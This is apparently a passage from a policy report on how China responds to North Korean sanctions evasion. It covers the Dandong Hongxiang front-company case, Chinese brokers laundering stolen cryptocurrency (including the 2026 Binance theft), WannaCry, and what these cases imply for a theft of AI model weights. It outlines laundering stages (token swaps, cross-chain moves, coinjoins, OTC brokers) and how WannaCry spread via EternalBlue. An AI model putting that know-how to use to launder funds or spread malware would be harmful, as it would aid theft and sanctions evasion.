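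The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd*, describes how Ma and three executives allegedly got around the ban. They set up or bought at least 22 front companies in places such as Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands, and opened accounts for them at 12 banks in China. When a North Korean firm wanted to buy something, Kwangson funded or guaranteed the purchase and a front company paid the seller. The American bank handling the transaction saw only a payment from an unsanctioned trading firm.

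In December 2009, Kwangson's office in Dandong hired Dandong Hongxiang to pay for $6.85 million of refined sugar. The company's dollar transactions through American banks rose from about $1.3 million in the three years before the Treasury's ban to about $110 million between 2011 and 2014.

Two research groups, C4ADS in Washington and the Asan Institute in Seoul, independently found Ma's network using public records. C4ADS's *In China's Shadow* (2016) started from 39 ships linked to North Korea and looked up their owners, then the owners' directors, then the directors' other companies. This produced a list of 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies. One of the original 39 ships led to Ma.

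The researchers found that her company had advertised four products with possible military or nuclear uses. It had also sent North Korea two shipments of aluminium oxide, worth $253,219 in total, as recently as September 2015. Aluminium oxide can protect uranium centrifuges from corrosion but also has many ordinary uses, and the researchers could not identify the final user. They also found that the company owned 30 per cent of the Chilbosan, the Shenyang hotel that defectors linked to North Korean hackers.

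### The order of events in 2016

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | North Korea carries out its fourth nuclear test |
| 3 August | An American judge signs a secret criminal complaint against Ma, her company and three executives |
| August | American prosecutors visit Beijing twice to describe the allegations |
| 2 September | Chinese authorities freeze Ma's stake in the company |
| 9 September | North Korea carries out its fifth nuclear test |
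| Mid-September | Police in Liaoning, the province that includes Dandong, announce an investigation |
| 19 September | C4ADS and the Asan Institute publish their study |
| 26 September | The United States announces charges and sanctions |

*U.S. and China Vow Greater Cooperation After North Korean Nuclear Test* (Toh, 2016) gives the dates of the visits and the freeze. Neither the study nor the fifth nuclear test can have prompted the freeze, which was China's first move, because the study came out 17 days later and the test took place a week later.

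The prosecutors' visits explain China's inquiry much better. An American law enforcement official said the visits had compelled China to act, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*. The official had an interest in taking the credit, but the timing supports the claim. The Americans also told Beijing about the complaint before making it public, which gave Chinese police a few weeks to open their own case. When the charges came out, China could point to an inquiry already under way.

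The American announcement covered the same five defendants as the secret complaint. Prosecutors accused them of evading sanctions and laundering money, and the Treasury put them on its sanctions list. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* adds that the government asked a court to freeze the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts so that it could be confiscated. Prosecutors did not accuse the banks of any wrongdoing.

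North Koreans in China may also have been affected. Daily NK's *China denies exit to N. Korean trading company representatives amid Hongxiang investigation* cites an unnamed source who said China was preventing North Korean traders with ties to Ma's business partners from going home. The article also reports that the North Korean government had not yet intervened on their behalf.

### What became of Ma

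Ma disappeared from public view. Police in Shenyang arrested her in September 2016, according to a Daily NK article quoted by the Korea specialist Katzeff Silberstein. Two months later a technology company removed her as chairwoman, saying that it could not reach her and that her relatives did not know the details of her situation. Myers visited businesses registered in her name but run by her husband, where a worker said, "His wife was arrested, but he is fine."

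The main company closed, but in August 2017 the Los Angeles Times' *To make North Korean sanctions stick, the 'gloves are off' for U.S* found a travel agency, a restaurant and a cargo firm in the group still open. By January 2018 the authorities had unfrozen the three executives' shares, which suggests the executives no longer faced charges in China.

That month the Chinese government made its first statement on the case in a year. It told Myers that Ma and others were under investigation for "economic crimes", but that investigators had not yet found evidence that they were "directly involved" in North Korea's nuclear missile development. The denial was narrow, because the American charges were mainly about dollar payments for a sanctioned bank, which the quoted statement did not address.

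An American grand jury indicted Ma, the three executives and the company in July 2019 (Taipei Times, 2019). An American trial is unlikely because China and the United States have no extradition treaty. No Chinese conviction of any of the four is publicly known. A Chinese court may have tried Ma in secret, or the police may have dropped the case.

Closing one company did not stop the trade. In 2020, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London found that other businesses in Dandong were still importing North Korean coal and buying goods that could be used in weapons (Ridgwell, 2020, *Chinese Border City Enables Sanctions Evasion, Report Claims*).

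### Why Beijing acted

Several things made it easier for China to cooperate in 2016. North Korea's nuclear tests had angered Beijing, which had agreed to tougher UN sanctions in March. The American evidence was detailed, and Beijing knew it would soon become public. Congress had passed a law that year to push China into penalising companies that traded with North Korea. "If the United States makes concrete allegations, China has to oblige," said Cheng Xiaohe, a North Korea expert at Renmin University in Beijing.

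Ma was also a convenient target. In September the provincial legislature expelled her and 451 other delegates for winning their seats through bribery, so she may already have lost her political protection. But she can't have been out of favour for long, because the Commerce Ministry had given her group a rare licence to import oil products in June. Cheng thought Beijing might use a case against one fairly small company to warn bigger businesses, such as banks. American prosecutors made this easier by choosing not to accuse the banks. Washington was less patient the following year, when FinCEN (2017), the Treasury's financial crime unit, cut off the Bank of Dandong, in which Ma's company had owned a stake, from the American financial system.

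Finally, the police could treat the matter as a Chinese crime. Beijing objects to American sanctions that the UN has not approved, and the Security Council did not list Kwangson until March 2016, after the last payments in the indictment. Arresting Ma for helping Kwangson would therefore have looked like enforcing American law. The police announcement used the phrase "serious economic crimes", which could cover almost anything. China also had its own rule to apply, the Commerce Ministry's 2013 ban on sales of aluminium oxide to North Korea.

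It is hard to tell from this case alone which of these conditions mattered most, because they were all present at once. A foreign government had also privately reported the four IT teams to Beijing, and police could have charged the teams' Chinese landlords and partners with ordinary offences, yet China gave no sign of acting. In their case, North Korea had not held a nuclear test since 2017, and nothing suggests that Beijing expected American charges against a Chinese company within weeks. So pressure and alarm probably mattered more than the quality of the evidence or the choice of charge. This fits the view that China acts quietly and expects something in return.

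### The bankers and hackers China left alone

North Korean bankers have had much less trouble in China than Ma did. In September 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned several representatives of North Korean banks abroad, including some in China. In May 2020 American prosecutors charged dozens of people with moving more than $2.5 billion for North Korea's foreign exchange bank (Mallin, 2020, *US charges North Koreans, Chinese nationals in multi-billion dollar money laundering scheme*). Since November 2016 a UN resolution has required every member to expel people who work for North Korean banks, yet the bank official Yu Pu Ung was still doing business in Shenyang in early 2025.

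These bankers work for the North Korean state, so Beijing could not dismiss them as greedy local traders. But their nationality does not fully protect them from arrest. Daily NK has reported that Chinese police arrested a North Korean trade official over an illegal exchange of about a million dollars, and that the North Korean consulate became involved immediately. The report relies on an unnamed source, but it suggests that police will sometimes detain a North Korean official for breaking China's own financial rules.

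China has mostly left North Korean hackers and IT workers alone as well. The Wire China's *The Hackers Next Door* (2021) notes that Park Jin Hyok, a hacker under U.S. indictment, reportedly worked in Dalian for a few years. This is weak evidence that China shelters wanted men, because he seems to have gone home before the United States charged him. The case of Kejia Wang, an American who helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 100 companies, is more telling. The U.S. Department of Justice says he travelled to Shenyang and Dandong twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. An American court sentenced Wang, but there is no report of China arresting anyone he met.

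China's only known arrest of a North Korean IT worker for stealing technology came in 2025, and the victim was China. Asia Times' *Signs suggest Beijing's uneasy over growing Pyongyang-Moscow ties* reports that the arrest took place in Shenyang and that the worker stole drone technology. The suspect apparently had links to North Korea's main missile development agency and belonged to a wider network in China. China has also sent some IT workers home, but it is not known to have arrested any North Korean for hacking or defrauding a foreign company.

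Other countries have done more in public. Greig reports that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team credited Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina, but not China, with meaningful steps against the IT worker scheme by July 2026. Argentina, for example, froze assets and began investigating a woman suspected of laundering the workers' pay. An annex to the monitoring team's 2025 report, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists members of one IT team who had moved from Laos to China.

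China's enforcement also seems to loosen when relations with North Korea improve. After Kim met Xi in September 2025, North Korea sent more labourers abroad, according to The Insider (2025). Over three days that October, groups of 40 to 50 reportedly left for seafood plants in and near Dandong.

### If the stolen goods were model weights

A request for help with stolen model weights would meet some of the conditions present in the 2016 Dandong Hongxiang case. The operators in Shenyang would probably depend on a Chinese landlord, a server company or someone who had lent them an identity, and police could charge any of these helpers with an ordinary Chinese offence. Past cases suggest that Beijing would charge the helpers if Washington pressed hard enough, but would leave the operators alone or send them home.

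Evidence of AI theft would be harder to share, however. American prosecutors lost little by showing Chinese officials a set of bank transfers. To prove that a particular computer in Shenyang held a stolen model, they might have to tell China, the government most likely to want a copy, how they had traced the model and what it could do.

Even China's fast response in 2016 would be too slow to stop the theft of an AI model. The authorities froze Ma's stake 30 days after the American judge signed the complaint. In that time, hackers could send a one-terabyte model abroad 32 times over a 100-megabit connection, or three times at ten megabits per second. At one megabit per second, the freeze would come before they finished the first copy. The complaint was also late, since the last payments in the indictment were from September 2015, 11 months earlier. That delay mattered less for Dandong Hongxiang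 because its shares, offices and ships were still there when the police arrived.

Punishing a landlord or a server company a month after a theft could still make the next one harder, but it would not get the stolen model back.

Stopping the operators at the border would be more useful, provided police did it on the first day. Daily NK's account of the exit ban suggests that China can keep North Koreans in the country without formally arresting them. North Korea reportedly tolerated this in 2016, but Beijing was on much worse terms with Kim then than now, and might not want to risk it again.

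The drone arrest suggests another approach for Washington. Chinese police apparently will arrest a North Korean IT worker who steals from China. Some of the teams that cheat American companies also have Chinese victims, such as the hospital network that Mangyongdae's staff deceived. If American investigators could show that the people who stole the model had also broken into Chinese systems, Chinese police would have their own reason to raid the building and seize the computers.

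## Chinese brokers who launder stolen cryptocurrency, and Beijing's response to sanctions

Ma Xiaohong dealt in dollars, but since 2020 the United States has also named several Chinese traders who turned stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money for North Korean hackers. Their business is illegal in mainland China, so Beijing could arrest them without recognising American sanctions. There is no public record of it arresting any of them.

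### From stolen coins to spendable money

Stolen cryptocurrency is easy to move but hard to spend. Most blockchains are public ledgers, so anyone can follow the coins out of the victim's wallet, and an exchange that checks where its deposits come from may freeze them. The launderers have to get the coins to a buyer who will pay ordinary money before they are frozen.

They start by swapping dollar-pegged tokens, which their issuers can freeze, for bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. In the Binance theft, the hackers were too slow to swap much of the money. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971.1 million of its dollar tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle froze 823 million three minutes later.

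Next the launderers move the coins between blockchains. When they swap ether for bitcoin, the trail on the first ledger stops, and investigators have to search the second for a payment of about the right size at about the right time. A coinjoin, which combines many people's coins in a single transaction, makes the coins harder to trace. If ten people each put in one bitcoin and take one out at a new address, the ledger shows ten payments in and ten out but not which payment out matches which payment in.

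The launderers may then leave the coins alone until investigators have turned to other cases. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said laundering the Binance money could take months or even years, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026).

The last step is usually a sale to an over-the-counter broker, a dealer who buys cryptocurrency directly from a customer and pays in ordinary money. The stages overlap. In November, some of the Binance coins were still untouched while others had been moved across several blockchains.

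### Where the Binance money went

Two tracing firms have published enough figures for a rough account of the theft. The later figures, from Elliptic, appear in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | TRM Labs, 30 October | Elliptic, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from Binance | 6.36 | 6.43 |
| Frozen or seized | 2.7 | 2.85 |
| Still held in assets without an issuer (TRM) or in wallets tied to the theft (Elliptic) | 2.4 | 2.35 |
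| Remainder | 1.26 | 1.23 |

The totals differ because the firms value the coins differently. The remainder doesn't show how much North Korea has spent. At the end of October, much of it was probably in coins that the launderers had not finished swapping. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers* (2026) reports that a few days later they converted about 970,000 Solana tokens, worth roughly $97 million, into bitcoin. They also seem to have bought more ether. TRM Labs had counted little more than 420,000 ether in the attacker's possession in October, but the five wallets the launderers emptied in mid-November held a total of 488,000.

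AsiaOne reports estimates that by late November launderers had moved more than $600 million through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains, and $342 million through a coinjoin service. These amounts overlap because launderers sent some of the bitcoin they got from THORChain into coinjoins, and the THORChain figure may also count some coins twice.

Falling prices may explain part of the remainder too. On 2 November Chainalysis said the stolen bitcoin that had barely moved was worth $1.42 billion. If that was the 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance, each coin was worth about $77,700. Elliptic's figures for 20 November imply a price of about $64,500, so waiting less than three weeks would have cost the thieves roughly $240 million.

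Binance has not necessarily recovered the money that others froze. One independent investigator put the recovered amount at about $32 million, or 0.5 per cent of the theft, and even those coins remain locked until members of a blockchain network vote to release them. On 23 November American prosecutors asked a court for permanent control of over $1.1 billion. The US Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the total frozen, seized or returned at more than $2.9 billion. The court case does not add to that total because the authorities had already restrained those assets.

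Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi. An exchange that receives the coins may obey the order, but no court can stop a bitcoin transfer on the blockchain.

The launderers appear to have turned little of the money into cash so far. According to Elliptic, by 20 November they had used more than 27,000 wallets and made 90,000 transactions, over twice as many as at the start of the month, but there were few signs of a final sale. They may not need to sell much, because the theft was worth about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output. Redbord said that cashing out even a fraction would be a windfall.

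The current ownership of the coins is also unclear. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. He believes that the launderers then carry the risk of a freeze, and that Chinese criminals make the transfers that observers attribute to North Koreans.

Barnhart's account may not apply to all of the Binance money. Few criminal groups could afford to buy billions of dollars in coins up front, and three weeks after the theft nobody had moved the 18,270 bitcoin. But if he is right about a large part of it, Chinese police could disrupt the laundering by arresting Chinese criminals, without detaining any North Koreans.

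### The dispute over THORChain

On 31 October the FBI published a list of the thieves' wallet addresses and asked cryptocurrency services to block them. Its request included the operators of the computers that run THORChain. Redbord called this "pretty extraordinary" because the FBI seldom singles out a service in this way.

THORChain's computers jointly control pools of different coins. A customer sends ether to one pool, and the computers approve a payment in bitcoin from another. The customer doesn't need to open an account or show identification. According to its website, THORChain does not "censor" transactions. Greig reports that several platforms argued they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from making transactions.

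Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, defended it in a video in late November. He said 98 per cent of its trading served people's financial freedom, and that criminals would find another exchange if it closed. They might, but a slower or smaller service would still give investigators more time. The operators also profit from the trade. TRM Labs estimates that swaps of the Binance money earned THORChain as much as $1 million in fees.

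Decentralisation makes it harder, but not impossible, for a network to block a thief. After the Bybit theft in 2025, some THORChain operators voted to halt trading in ether, but others reversed the decision within minutes. The network could have stopped the trades if enough operators had agreed.

Beijing can do little about the mixing stage, since the operators are spread across countries and many are anonymous. It has more influence over the next stage, when launderers turn the coins into cash. Elliptic says that even after a coinjoin, they still have to move the coins through other services, such as a broker, to cash out, and many of the brokers North Korea uses are in China.

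### Why the brokers are often Chinese

A broker who buys stolen bitcoin needs ordinary money to pay for it and someone to take the coins afterwards. Many people in China can supply the money. Chinese citizens may normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year, so anyone who wants to move more abroad has a reason to use an underground bank.

Suppose a factory owner wants to move a million dollars out of China. The owner pays yuan into a Chinese bank account that a broker controls. The broker uses most of the yuan to pay North Korea for a million dollars' worth of bitcoin, sends the bitcoin to the owner's wallet abroad, and keeps the difference. No money has crossed the border through a bank, and the owner may not know where the bitcoin came from.

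Yuan are also useful to North Korea because China accounts for nearly all of its official trade. The broker can pay a Chinese supplier without first sending the money to Pyongyang. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group* notes that the proceeds of North Korean hacking often end up at Chinese financial institutions.

Online marketplaces help criminals find brokers. One of them, the Chinese-language Xinbi Guarantee, holds customers' money in escrow so that buyers and sellers who don't trust each other can still do business. It mainly serves Southeast Asia's scam industry. The US Treasury estimates that it has handled more than $24 billion since 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

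The United States sanctioned Xinbi and the developers of its payment wallet and messaging app in September 2026, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026). The messaging service Telegram has also banned Xinbi. Because Xinbi has its own wallet and messaging app, it may be able to survive both measures.

Cambodia's Huione Group, which ran a similar market and a payments business, had a clearer link to North Korea. FinCEN found that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. In October 2025 it cut the group off from the American financial system. North Korean money made up less than 1 per cent of the total, so Huione did not depend on it. Many other brokers probably do not either, and could drop North Korea if its business began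 to attract police attention.

### The people Washington has named

In April 2018 an employee of a cryptocurrency exchange downloaded North Korean malware, and North Korean hackers stole coins worth $250 million. The US Treasury says two Chinese men, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, received about $91 million of this and another $9.5 million from a second theft. They passed the coins among their own addresses to hide the source. Tian moved more than $34 million through a bank account he had newly linked to an exchange. He also put nearly $1.4 million into iTunes gift cards, which some exchanges accept as payment for bitcoin.

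The United States charged and sanctioned both men on 2 March 2020. FDD's *U.S. Sanctions and Indicts Chinese Enablers of North Korean Cyber Theft* (2020), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours strict sanctions, argues that the case exposed weak controls at Chinese banks. Tian's new bank account supports that criticism, because the bank should have noticed a sum as large as $34 million.

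In April 2023 American prosecutors charged two brokers, Wu Huihui in China and Cheng Hung Man in Hong Kong. Wu converted millions of dollars' worth of stolen cryptocurrency in 2021, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity*. Cheng worked with him and used front companies to get payments past banks' checks.

The same indictment named Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean representative of Korea Kwangson, the bank that Ma's company had served. Sim told the brokers to pay front companies, which then bought tobacco, communications devices and other goods for North Korea. He also received tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, some of it from IT workers' pay. By the time the United States sanctioned him, he had moved to Dandong.

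TRM Labs' *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged* adds that the indictment included a third broker, whom prosecutors knew only by an online name. American investigators could follow the broker's transactions but not identify the broker. Chinese police could check the bank accounts and phone records.

In December 2024 the United States sanctioned Lu Huaying and Zhang Jian, two Chinese citizens who had exchanged money for Sim. They were in the United Arab Emirates, where Chinese police could not simply arrest them. In November 2025 it sanctioned eight more people and two organisations. The organisations were Mangyongdae, the company with IT teams in Shenyang and Dandong, and Ryujong Credit Bank, which the US Treasury accuses of laundering money and sending North Korea's foreign earnings home.

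Russians also launder cryptocurrency for North Korea. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that the Treasury sanctioned Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas the day before the Binance theft. The Treasury accuses each of handling about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company. The sums are small compared with the Binance theft, but the cases suggest that North Korea would have some alternatives if China arrested its brokers.

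China is not publicly known to have arrested Tian, Li, Wu or Sim, nor is Hong Kong known to have arrested Cheng. The police may have acted against them without announcing it. Ma's disappearance attracted attention partly because she chaired a company that had to replace her, but a lone trader could disappear unnoticed. Still, more than six years after Tian and Li were charged, Beijing has not claimed any action against either of them.

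### Beijing's objection and its own laws

China's foreign ministry says it opposes sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved, and calls American attempts to apply them to Chinese citizens "long-arm jurisdiction". A 2021 law lets Beijing retaliate against foreigners who help impose such measures. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, said in 2022 that the city had no legal basis for enforcing other countries' unilateral sanctions.

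This explains why Beijing doesn't arrest people just for being on an American list, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring what they did. A broker who knowingly pays the Reconnaissance General Bureau's hackers for stolen coins is breaking UN sanctions that China accepts. Those sanctions also require China to expel North Korean bankers like Sim.

Chinese police could more easily use China's own laws. In September 2021 the central bank and nine other agencies declared all business in cryptocurrency trading illegal. A broker who uses cryptocurrency to exchange yuan for foreign money can go to prison for running an illegal business, though owning cryptocurrency is not itself a crime. In August 2024 China's highest court and prosecutors' office listed "virtual asset" transactions as a way of laundering criminal proceeds.

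The authorities do enforce these rules. A court in Hangzhou sentenced a man surnamed Zhao to seven years in prison for helping customers exchange yuan and Emirati dirhams through Tether's dollar token. In May 2024 police in Chengdu announced 193 arrests across 26 provinces over an underground bank that had used the same token to move 13.8 billion yuan, or about $1.9 billion. Wu's business seems to have been much the same.

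The mainland's ban does not cover Hong Kong, which licenses cryptocurrency exchanges. Trading cryptocurrency is not an offence there, so police would need evidence that Cheng had knowingly handled stolen money or broken UN sanctions.

### Why the brokers have not visibly faced these laws

Chinese police may already have arrested some of North Korea's brokers without realising it. Officers investigating an underground bank see thousands of payments between strangers. Stolen coins may pass through a coinjoin before they reach a broker, and the broker may not know where they came from either. The 193 people arrested in the Chengdu case could have included someone who had handled North Korean money, and the case could have proceeded without anyone mentioning it.

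But ignorance can't explain the cases of Tian, Li and Wu, because the United States published their names and described what they had done. Beijing may not want to appear to take orders from Washington. It could avoid this in Ma's case because American prosecutors had first approached Chinese officials in private, but it is not publicly known whether they did the same with the cryptocurrency brokers. If they went public first, they made it harder for Beijing to cooperate.

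Who the victims are probably matters too. Chinese police have pursued fraud and money laundering far beyond China's borders when Chinese citizens lost money. In January 2026 they took custody of Chen Zhi, a businessman arrested by Cambodia and accused by American prosecutors of running scam compounds. They had no comparable reason to act for the exchange that lost $250 million in 2018, and they have none for Binance, which has no licence to operate in mainland China.

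Beijing may also tolerate the brokers because the money they move helps keep North Korea stable and pays Chinese suppliers. That would fit China's general policy, but no published evidence shows that officials have protected a broker for this reason. Corrupt officials could also protect brokers in a particular city. In most cases, it would be enough to explain the inaction if the police didn't know about the North Korean connection or had other priorities. A political choice is more likely for the few brokers whom Washington has named.

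The brokers are a fairly easy test of China's willingness to act, because arresting a Chinese citizen for an ordinary Chinese crime should do little damage to the friendship with Kim (a low T in the earlier comparison). Beijing's apparent inaction therefore suggests that it sees little harm in the thefts (a low H) or has felt little pressure from Washington (a low W). This is a reason to doubt that China will help with routine North Korean crime, but it is weaker evidence of how China would respond to a theft that frightened its leaders.

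### Stolen weights would not need a broker

For investigators, the most useful feature of the cryptocurrency thefts is that the hackers may depend for months on people in China who have bank accounts, businesses and families there. A thief can run a stolen AI model without converting it into anything else, so North Korea would not depend on those people at all if it kept the weights for its own use.

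North Korea would also need Chinese brokers to launder the payment if it sold a stolen AI model for cryptocurrency. Arresting them could only stop North Korea from spending the money, because the buyer would already have a copy of the model. If North Korea traded the model's weights for chips or computing time, there would be no cryptocurrency payment to stop.

North Korea might also use a broker to buy the hardware for running the model. The two-server setup in the earlier example costs about $1 million, so the hackers would have to launder only one dollar in every 6,360 they took from Binance. China would have to shut down almost the whole network of brokers to prevent that. By contrast, arresting a few of the larger brokers could cost North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars after a cryptocurrency theft.

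## WannaCry and what China and Russia say when North Korea is blamed

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers in tens of thousands of Chinese institutions and inside Russia's interior ministry. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. China and Russia did not, and no public record shows either of them punishing anyone for it. The arrest of a North Korean IT worker in 2025 suggests that Chinese police act when China is the victim, but China's response to this much larger attack is evidence against that.

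### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It was also a worm, so it copied itself between computers without anyone opening an attachment.

WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built and lost. EternalBlue exploited a mistake in how Windows handled file-sharing requests. A carefully malformed request made a computer run the sender's code without asking for a password. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. The fix protected computers that had installed it, but many had not. In China, many computers ran pirated copies of Windows that missed updates.

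The outbreak began on Friday 12 May. On each computer it infected, WannaCry first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and shut down if it got an answer. Otherwise, it encrypted the computer's files, displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, and searched the local network and random internet addresses for other machines with the flaw. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the web address and registered it that afternoon. This stopped most new infections but could not unlock files already encrypted.

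The WannaCry worm locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to WSKG's *U.S. says North Korea directly responsible for WannaCry ransomware attack*. If every victim had paid, the hackers would have made $90 million. They collected about $140,000, so fewer than 500 victims paid.

### The damage in China and Russia

Tech Wire Asia's *US should take some blame for cyberattack* (2017) reports that WannaCry had hit about 30,000 Chinese organisations by the second day. Mozur and Perlez, writing in the New York Times a few days later, put the number at 40,000.

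Universities were badly affected, and some students lost access to their theses shortly before graduation. AsiaNews' *Beijing, schools and government offices hit by Ransomware* (2017) reports that the worm reached at least 10,000 schools and colleges. The Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 counted only 4,341 educational institutions among 29,372 victims, about 15 per cent. The firm explained that some Chinese internet providers had blocked the file-sharing connection for home users after earlier worms, but it was still open on the university network.

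Some public offices could not issue licences. About 20,000 petrol stations belonging to the state oil company CNPC went offline, so drivers had to pay in cash.

Russia's interior ministry said WannaCry had infected about 1,000 of its computers, less than 1 per cent of the total. The mobile operator MegaFon struggled to run its call centres. Russian Railways found the worm on its network but said that trains kept running. The Russian security firm Kaspersky recorded more attempted infections in Russia than anywhere else on the first day, although it has an unusually large number of customers there.

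WannaCry harmed both China and Russia, but most of the disruption passed within days. Foreign governments formally blamed North Korea seven months later, when punishing it could only have discouraged another attack.

### Whom Beijing and Moscow blamed

By 16 May, security researchers were linking WannaCry to North Korea. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said she had no information to share about where the attack came from or whether North Korea might be involved, according to Fortune's *Researchers Think the WannaCry Ransomware Attack Is Similar to Those From North* (2017).

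Chinese state media had more to say about the United States, and China Daily wrote that the NSA should "shoulder some blame". The China Project's *China points finger at America, not North Korea, for cyber attacks* (2017) reports that in the same editorial, the newspaper insisted there were no clues to who was behind the program and called on China to develop its own core technologies. China's banking regulator announced that it would strengthen the country's banks' defences.

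The state allowed some coverage of the North Korean theory. Mozur and Perlez found that Chinese news organisations, including state-run ones, reported the possible link within hours, but on inside pages and in less prominent places on their websites. Several news portals also mentioned Kaspersky's evidence. Users of the social media site Weibo mostly blamed the United States, and some doubted that North Korea was capable of the attack.

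President Vladimir Putin, in Beijing for a summit on 15 May, said Russia had nothing to do with the attack. He claimed that Microsoft's management had named American intelligence as the original source of the virus. This was an exaggeration. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had written that the attackers used code stolen from the NSA, not that the NSA had made WannaCry. Smith compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military.

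Smith's comparison makes WannaCry the closest precedent for an attack with stolen model weights. An American organisation built a powerful hacking tool and failed to keep it secret, and North Koreans used it in an attack that spread to China. The precedent is not exact, because the Shadow Brokers had published the tool and the North Koreans only had to download it. China responded by improving its defences and criticising the Americans who had lost the tool. If North Koreans used an American company's stolen model to break into Chinese banks, Beijing could easily respond the same way, and the company would be an even more convenient target for blame than a spy agency.

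### The evidence and the December announcement

The first evidence pointing to North Korea came from Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, who noticed that an early version of WannaCry shared some code with programs Lazarus had used. But programmers copy one another's code, and a hacker can do so to mislead investigators. John Miller of the security firm FireEye said in a Reuters article carried by Fortune that the similarities were "not unique enough" to strongly suggest a common author.

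In June 2017 the NSA linked WannaCry to North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau in an unpublished assessment. The evidence included a range of internet addresses in China that the bureau had used before, according to a press report quoted in *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea* (Schneier, 2017). Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, was sceptical and wanted more detailed evidence than the agency would probably be comfortable releasing.

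Chinese police could have started with the addresses, since a telecoms company can usually tell who rented one. It is not publicly known whether Washington passed them on or whether Chinese investigators already had them.

On 19 December 2017 Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, publicly accused North Korea of the WannaCry attack. Britain's cyber security agency judged it "highly likely" that Lazarus was responsible, according to Fortune's *Britain Joins U.S. in Blaming North Korea for WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017). The Australian Government's *Attributing the ‘WannaCry’ ramsomware to North Korea* (2017) confirmed the finding the next day, citing Australia's own intelligence agencies and consultations with allies. Japan gave a more openly political reason for its support. Speaking for the foreign ministry in *The U.S. Statement on North Korea’s Cyberattacks*, Maruyama (2017)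 said Japan backed the American announcement "from the perspective of maximizing pressure on North Korea".

China and Russia did not join the accusation against North Korea. Both voted for tighter UN sanctions three days later, but in response to a North Korean missile test. North Korea denied the accusation and called it a "grave political provocation", as DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017) reports.

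### Spying on a partner

WannaCry spread at random, so Chinese and Russian officials could regard their countries' losses as accidental. But North Korean spies have also deliberately chosen Russian and Chinese targets.

In August 2023 Reuters and the security firm SentinelOne revealed that North Korean hackers had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian company near Moscow that develops hypersonic and ballistic missiles. The hackers had access for at least five months, until the company's IT staff noticed strange traffic in May 2022. SentinelOne learned of the break-in because a Russian employee who was investigating it accidentally leaked internal emails. The firm found traces of the North Korean group APT37 in the email server and a program used by Lazarus, another North Korean group, on other machines. Reuters could not establish what, if anything, the hackers had taken.

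A month later Microsoft reported that North Korean groups had also broken into a Russian aerospace research institute in March 2023 and sent deceptive emails to Russian diplomats.

Russia did not publicly accuse North Korea of any of this, although in June 2023 its security service, the FSB, had publicly accused the NSA of infecting thousands of iPhones in Russia. Five weeks after the Mashinostroyeniya story appeared, Putin received Kim at a Russian space centre. The Russian government may have decided that getting North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine mattered more than getting an apology.

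In China, it is security companies that name the hackers. Qihoo 360 calls Lazarus APT-C-26 and Kimsuky APT-C-55. In January 2021 it described a campaign in which Lazarus operators posed as security researchers online, befriended real ones, including some in China, and sent them infected files, supposedly for a joint project. Tencent's security team had earlier reported attacks on people trading between China and South Korea, and suspected APT37.

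Even these companies sometimes avoid naming North Korea. Qi An Xin, another large Chinese security firm, has described Lazarus as a group with a suspected "Northeast Asian" background. People in the industry know this means North Korea, but the company avoids accusing a Chinese ally in print. Its customers still get the technical details they need to protect themselves, and the Chinese foreign ministry doesn't have to explain a public accusation to Pyongyang.

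These reports make it hard to believe that Chinese officials don't know about Lazarus and its attacks on people in China. They don't need the FBI for that information.

### From Sony to Binance

The two governments have responded in much the same way to other hacks, including ones that did not affect them.

| Attack | China's public reply | Russia's public reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Opposed all cyberattacks and told Washington and Pyongyang to talk to each other | Said Washington had offered no proof and that North Korea's anger at Sony's film was understandable |
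| WannaCry, 2017 | Had no information to share in May; did not join the December accusation | Blamed American intelligence for the tool; did not join the December accusation |
| Bybit, 2025 | No known statement accepting the FBI's finding | No known statement accepting the FBI's finding |
| Binance, 2026 | "Not aware of the situation" | No known official reply |

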